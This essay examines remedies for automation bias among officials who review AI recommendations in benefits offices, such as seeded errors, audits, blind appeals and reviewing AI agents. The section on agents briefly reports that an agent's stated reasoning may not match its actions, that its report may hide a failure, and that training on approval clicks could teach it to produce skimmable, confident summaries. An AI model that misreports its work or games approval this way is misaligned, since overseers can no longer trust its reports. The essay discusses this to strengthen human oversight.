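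It is uncertain whether having to give reasons makes people more careful. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates had to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. But Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat propose an experiment on whether accountability weakens selective adherence. Its results would be especially relevant to officials who reject advice only for claimants they like.

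*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* distinguishes accountability, an obligation to justify a decision, from responsibility, which people can take on themselves. A form can make reviewers accountable without making them feel responsible, which may be why imposing accountability did little to reduce automation bias among the pilots.

Officials can also satisfy the duty by pasting in a stock sentence or letting a language model write one. A form that required a fact missing from the AI's summary would be harder to complete without reading the file.

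### Limits on files per reviewer

A caseload limit gives officials the time that every other form of checking needs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own assessments towards an AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if the AI is accurate, but time pressure doesn't make it more accurate. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence from Lyell and Coiera (2017) that reducing people's mental load reduces automation bias.

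Spending five minutes on each of 300 files would take 25 hours, so the office would need between three and four reviewers instead of the one it has now.

A limit doesn't give anyone a reason to spend the extra time checking. At a 2% error rate, the official in the model would choose to spend about 50 seconds on a file even if her manager allowed five minutes.

### Seeded errors

Adding files with known mistakes to those an official reviews gives her more to find. Suppose her 300 files contain 6 real errors. If the department adds 27 files with seeded errors, about 10% of the files she reads will contain an error, and the longest check worth making rises from 50 seconds to 4.2 minutes, provided she cares as much about catching a planted error as a real one. She will also have 9% more files, and she still needs the time to read them.

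Evans and colleagues' mammogram study showed that seeding is possible in real work, though they used it to measure how much radiologists missed, not to improve their attention. Officials could learn from feedback which errors they had missed, but feedback could also backfire if errors remain rare, as it seemed to in the search experiments.

Estimating how often an individual official catches seeds takes many of them. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed seed to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn it into a performance score.

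Errors planted to test officials have to resemble real mistakes. If most are extra zeros and wrong dates, officials may learn to catch those but still miss a misapplied eligibility rule. The office also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before a letter goes out, because one left in could cause it to wrongly refuse someone's claim.

### Deciding some claims without AI

An office could have officials decide a small, random share of claims without any AI output. This would keep their skills in use and give the department decisions to compare with the software's. The trials in Douglas and Northampton counties show that public agencies can withhold a tool at random during real work, though they tested the tool's effect, not whether withholding it preserves skill.

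Disagreement between an official and the software doesn't show which of them is wrong. If officials working alone decide 8% of claims wrongly and the software 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on about 97 of every 1,000 yes-or-no claims. The official will be wrong in about 78 of these and the software in about 18. Someone else therefore has to examine the disagreements, and comparing their decisions won't reveal the one or two claims that both got wrong.

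The random sample also raises an ethical problem, because claimants in it are more likely to get a wrong decision if the software really is four times as accurate. The department can avoid most of this harm by settling disagreements before it sends a decision, but those claimants will wait longer.

### Auditing what officials accepted

Independent auditors check the recommendations that officials accepted for mistakes. They should decide each claim from the original documents before seeing the outcome, to avoid repeating any mistake the official made.

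Suppose an office accepts 1,000 recommendations a week and audits a random 50. If 4% of the accepted recommendations are wrong, the sample contains 2 errors on average. The chance that it contains none is about 0.96^50, or 13%, so an auditor who catches every error in the sample would still find nothing wrong in roughly one week in eight.

A clean audit is weak reassurance, since finding no errors in 50 files is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Auditors also miss errors, and if an auditor notices only 70% of them, the chance of a clean report rises to about 24%.

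Auditing a larger sample or combining several weeks of audits makes a clean report less likely. Auditing 50 files a week for four weeks gives about as much information as auditing 200 at once, but more people will have received wrong decisions before the result is in. To estimate a 4% error rate to within one percentage point, the office would need about 1,500 files, or seven months of audits at 50 a week.

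An auditor who targets the claims most likely to contain errors finds more of them for the same work. Suppose 100 of the week's 1,000 claims involve irregular incomes, and those 100 contain 30 of the 40 errors. The table assumes that the auditor notices every error and needs half an hour per file.

| Files audited each week | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding none | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
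| 50 at random | 2 | About 13% | 25 |
| 100 at random | 4 | About 2% | 50 |
| 200 at random | 8 | Under 0.1% | 100 |
| 50 with irregular incomes | 15 | Almost zero | 25 |
| 25 with irregular incomes and 25 others | 7.8 | Under 0.1% | 25 |

Auditing only claims with irregular incomes finds the most errors but gives no information about the other 900 claims. The split sample covers both groups, and the office can weight the results by group size to estimate the overall error rate. But the 25 files sampled from the larger group have about a 76% chance of containing none of its ten errors, so a new fault could go unnoticed there for weeks.

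Even a small audit can reveal a serious problem, as the Home Office's check of asylum summaries did, but its results are hard to interpret if the standard for failing a file is unclear. Finding a misapplied rule doesn't help earlier claimants unless the office reopens their cases.

### Appeals to someone who hasn't seen the output

A second reviewer adds little if the same output misleads her. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Having senior staff hear appeals would therefore help only partly if they saw the original recommendation.

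The experiment didn't test appeals, and its suggestions were wrong unusually often, in 12 of the last 40 cases. But its results are still a good reason to give the appeal officer the original documents and the claimant's new evidence, without the AI's score, summary or draft letter.

An appeal officer would still know that somebody had refused the claim. The office could hide this by mixing appeals with new claims, but a claimant who wants to argue against the stated reasons for refusal needs a reviewer who knows them. One solution is for the officer to decide from the documents first and then read the refusal and the claimant's objections. The office can afford to reassess every appeal in full mainly because so few people appeal, but the greatest weakness of this safeguard is that it therefore misses most refusals.

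### When an agent does most of the work

An AI agent can carry out many steps before anyone sees a result. For a housing claim, it might fetch tax records, email the landlord, calculate the claimant's income and draft a refusal. If the agent takes twelve such steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, about 22% of claims will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are unrelated and no later step corrects them.

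Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing the final output can't reliably catch such mistakes, and that the record of what the agent did is too long and arrives too fast for people to follow. Asking an official to approve each step leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

This changes how several of the remedies would work. An official can't easily form her own view first if the agent chooses which evidence to collect. Before the agent starts, she could instead list the evidence the claim needs, then check afterwards whether it is all there. Explanations become less trustworthy, because an agent's stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions, and its report may hide a failure. Auditors would therefore have to compare the report with the raw log, for instance to check whether the agent emailed the landlord.

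Seeded cases can test the agent as well as the official. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that the file is missing.

They would also reserve human attention for the steps that most need it. An agent could do routine work without permission, present related actions together, and stop for verification before anything consequential. In a benefits office, it might gather documents and calculate entitlements but have no power to stop a payment. This is sensible as long as the dangerous steps are easy to identify in advance, but some look routine. For example, an error in reading a tax record can decide the claim.

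Careless approvals could even make the agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train the agent to treat approval as success, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. That is a reason to train on audited decisions rather than approval clicks. Their paper collects and proposes remedies but doesn't test whether they work together.

### Three months of reviewing an AI's work

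*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI's work as part of their ordinary jobs. They spent three months checking an assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. They were also unsure what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that they had seen the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" in another.

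In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had written so far. Sharing gave tutors a sense of community, and filtering let them choose more stimulating conversations. In questionnaires, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery, but they still had doubts about whether their work mattered.

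Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a system that doesn't respond to a reviewer's corrections. In government, fixing this would mean telling officials what happened to the faults they reported. Colleen Taylor never managed to get that information from Robodebt's managers.

The study was small and measured how tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show whether they caught more mistakes after the changes. Some of the changes could even conflict with good review. If officials can choose the interesting files, the dull ones may go unreviewed, and those may contain most of the errors. The assistant in the study also only talked to students, whereas an agent that stops someone's rent payment does harm before anyone reads the log.

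### Decisions without a default answer

All these remedies try to limit the influence of an answer that is already on the screen. For some decisions, it may be better not to show one. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested a version of this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose police help more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

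A benefits screen could show "two payslips are missing" instead of "refuse". The official would still get help finding problems but would have to decide what they meant. This would probably weaken the influence of good recommendations as well as bad ones, so it suits decisions where the official has something to add.

Another option is to withhold the software's answer only when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, replacing inaccurate predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more problems (false negatives). The experimenters knew which predictions were inaccurate, and a department usually won't.

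The case for having no default is strongest for decisions that require judgement and can do serious harm, such as those about emergency housing, especially if nobody is likely to notice a mistake. Green's demand for proof before adoption would keep AI recommendations out of many such decisions until an agency could show that they helped.

Supporters of the mandates can reply that full manual review also harms people. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and each takes 45 minutes to decide by hand. The office needs 20 officials, each working 37.5 hours a week. If it has only ten, its backlog grows by 500 claims a week, and after ten weeks a new claimant has to wait ten weeks for a decision. People using their own judgement are also inconsistent, as the wide differences between Kentucky's judges showed.

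The reply is a good argument against reviewing everything manually, but an office can combine the two approaches. Software could grant some claims and pass the rest to officials, which would shorten the queue. But the officials would know that every claim they received had failed the software's test, and might start out suspicious, as Dutch officials may have done.

It would be safer to choose in advance which types of claim get no recommendation, whatever the software would have recommended. If these make up a tenth of the 1,000 claims, deciding them by hand takes 75 hours a week. Five-minute checks on the other 900 take another 75. The office would need four officials, compared with 20 for full manual review.
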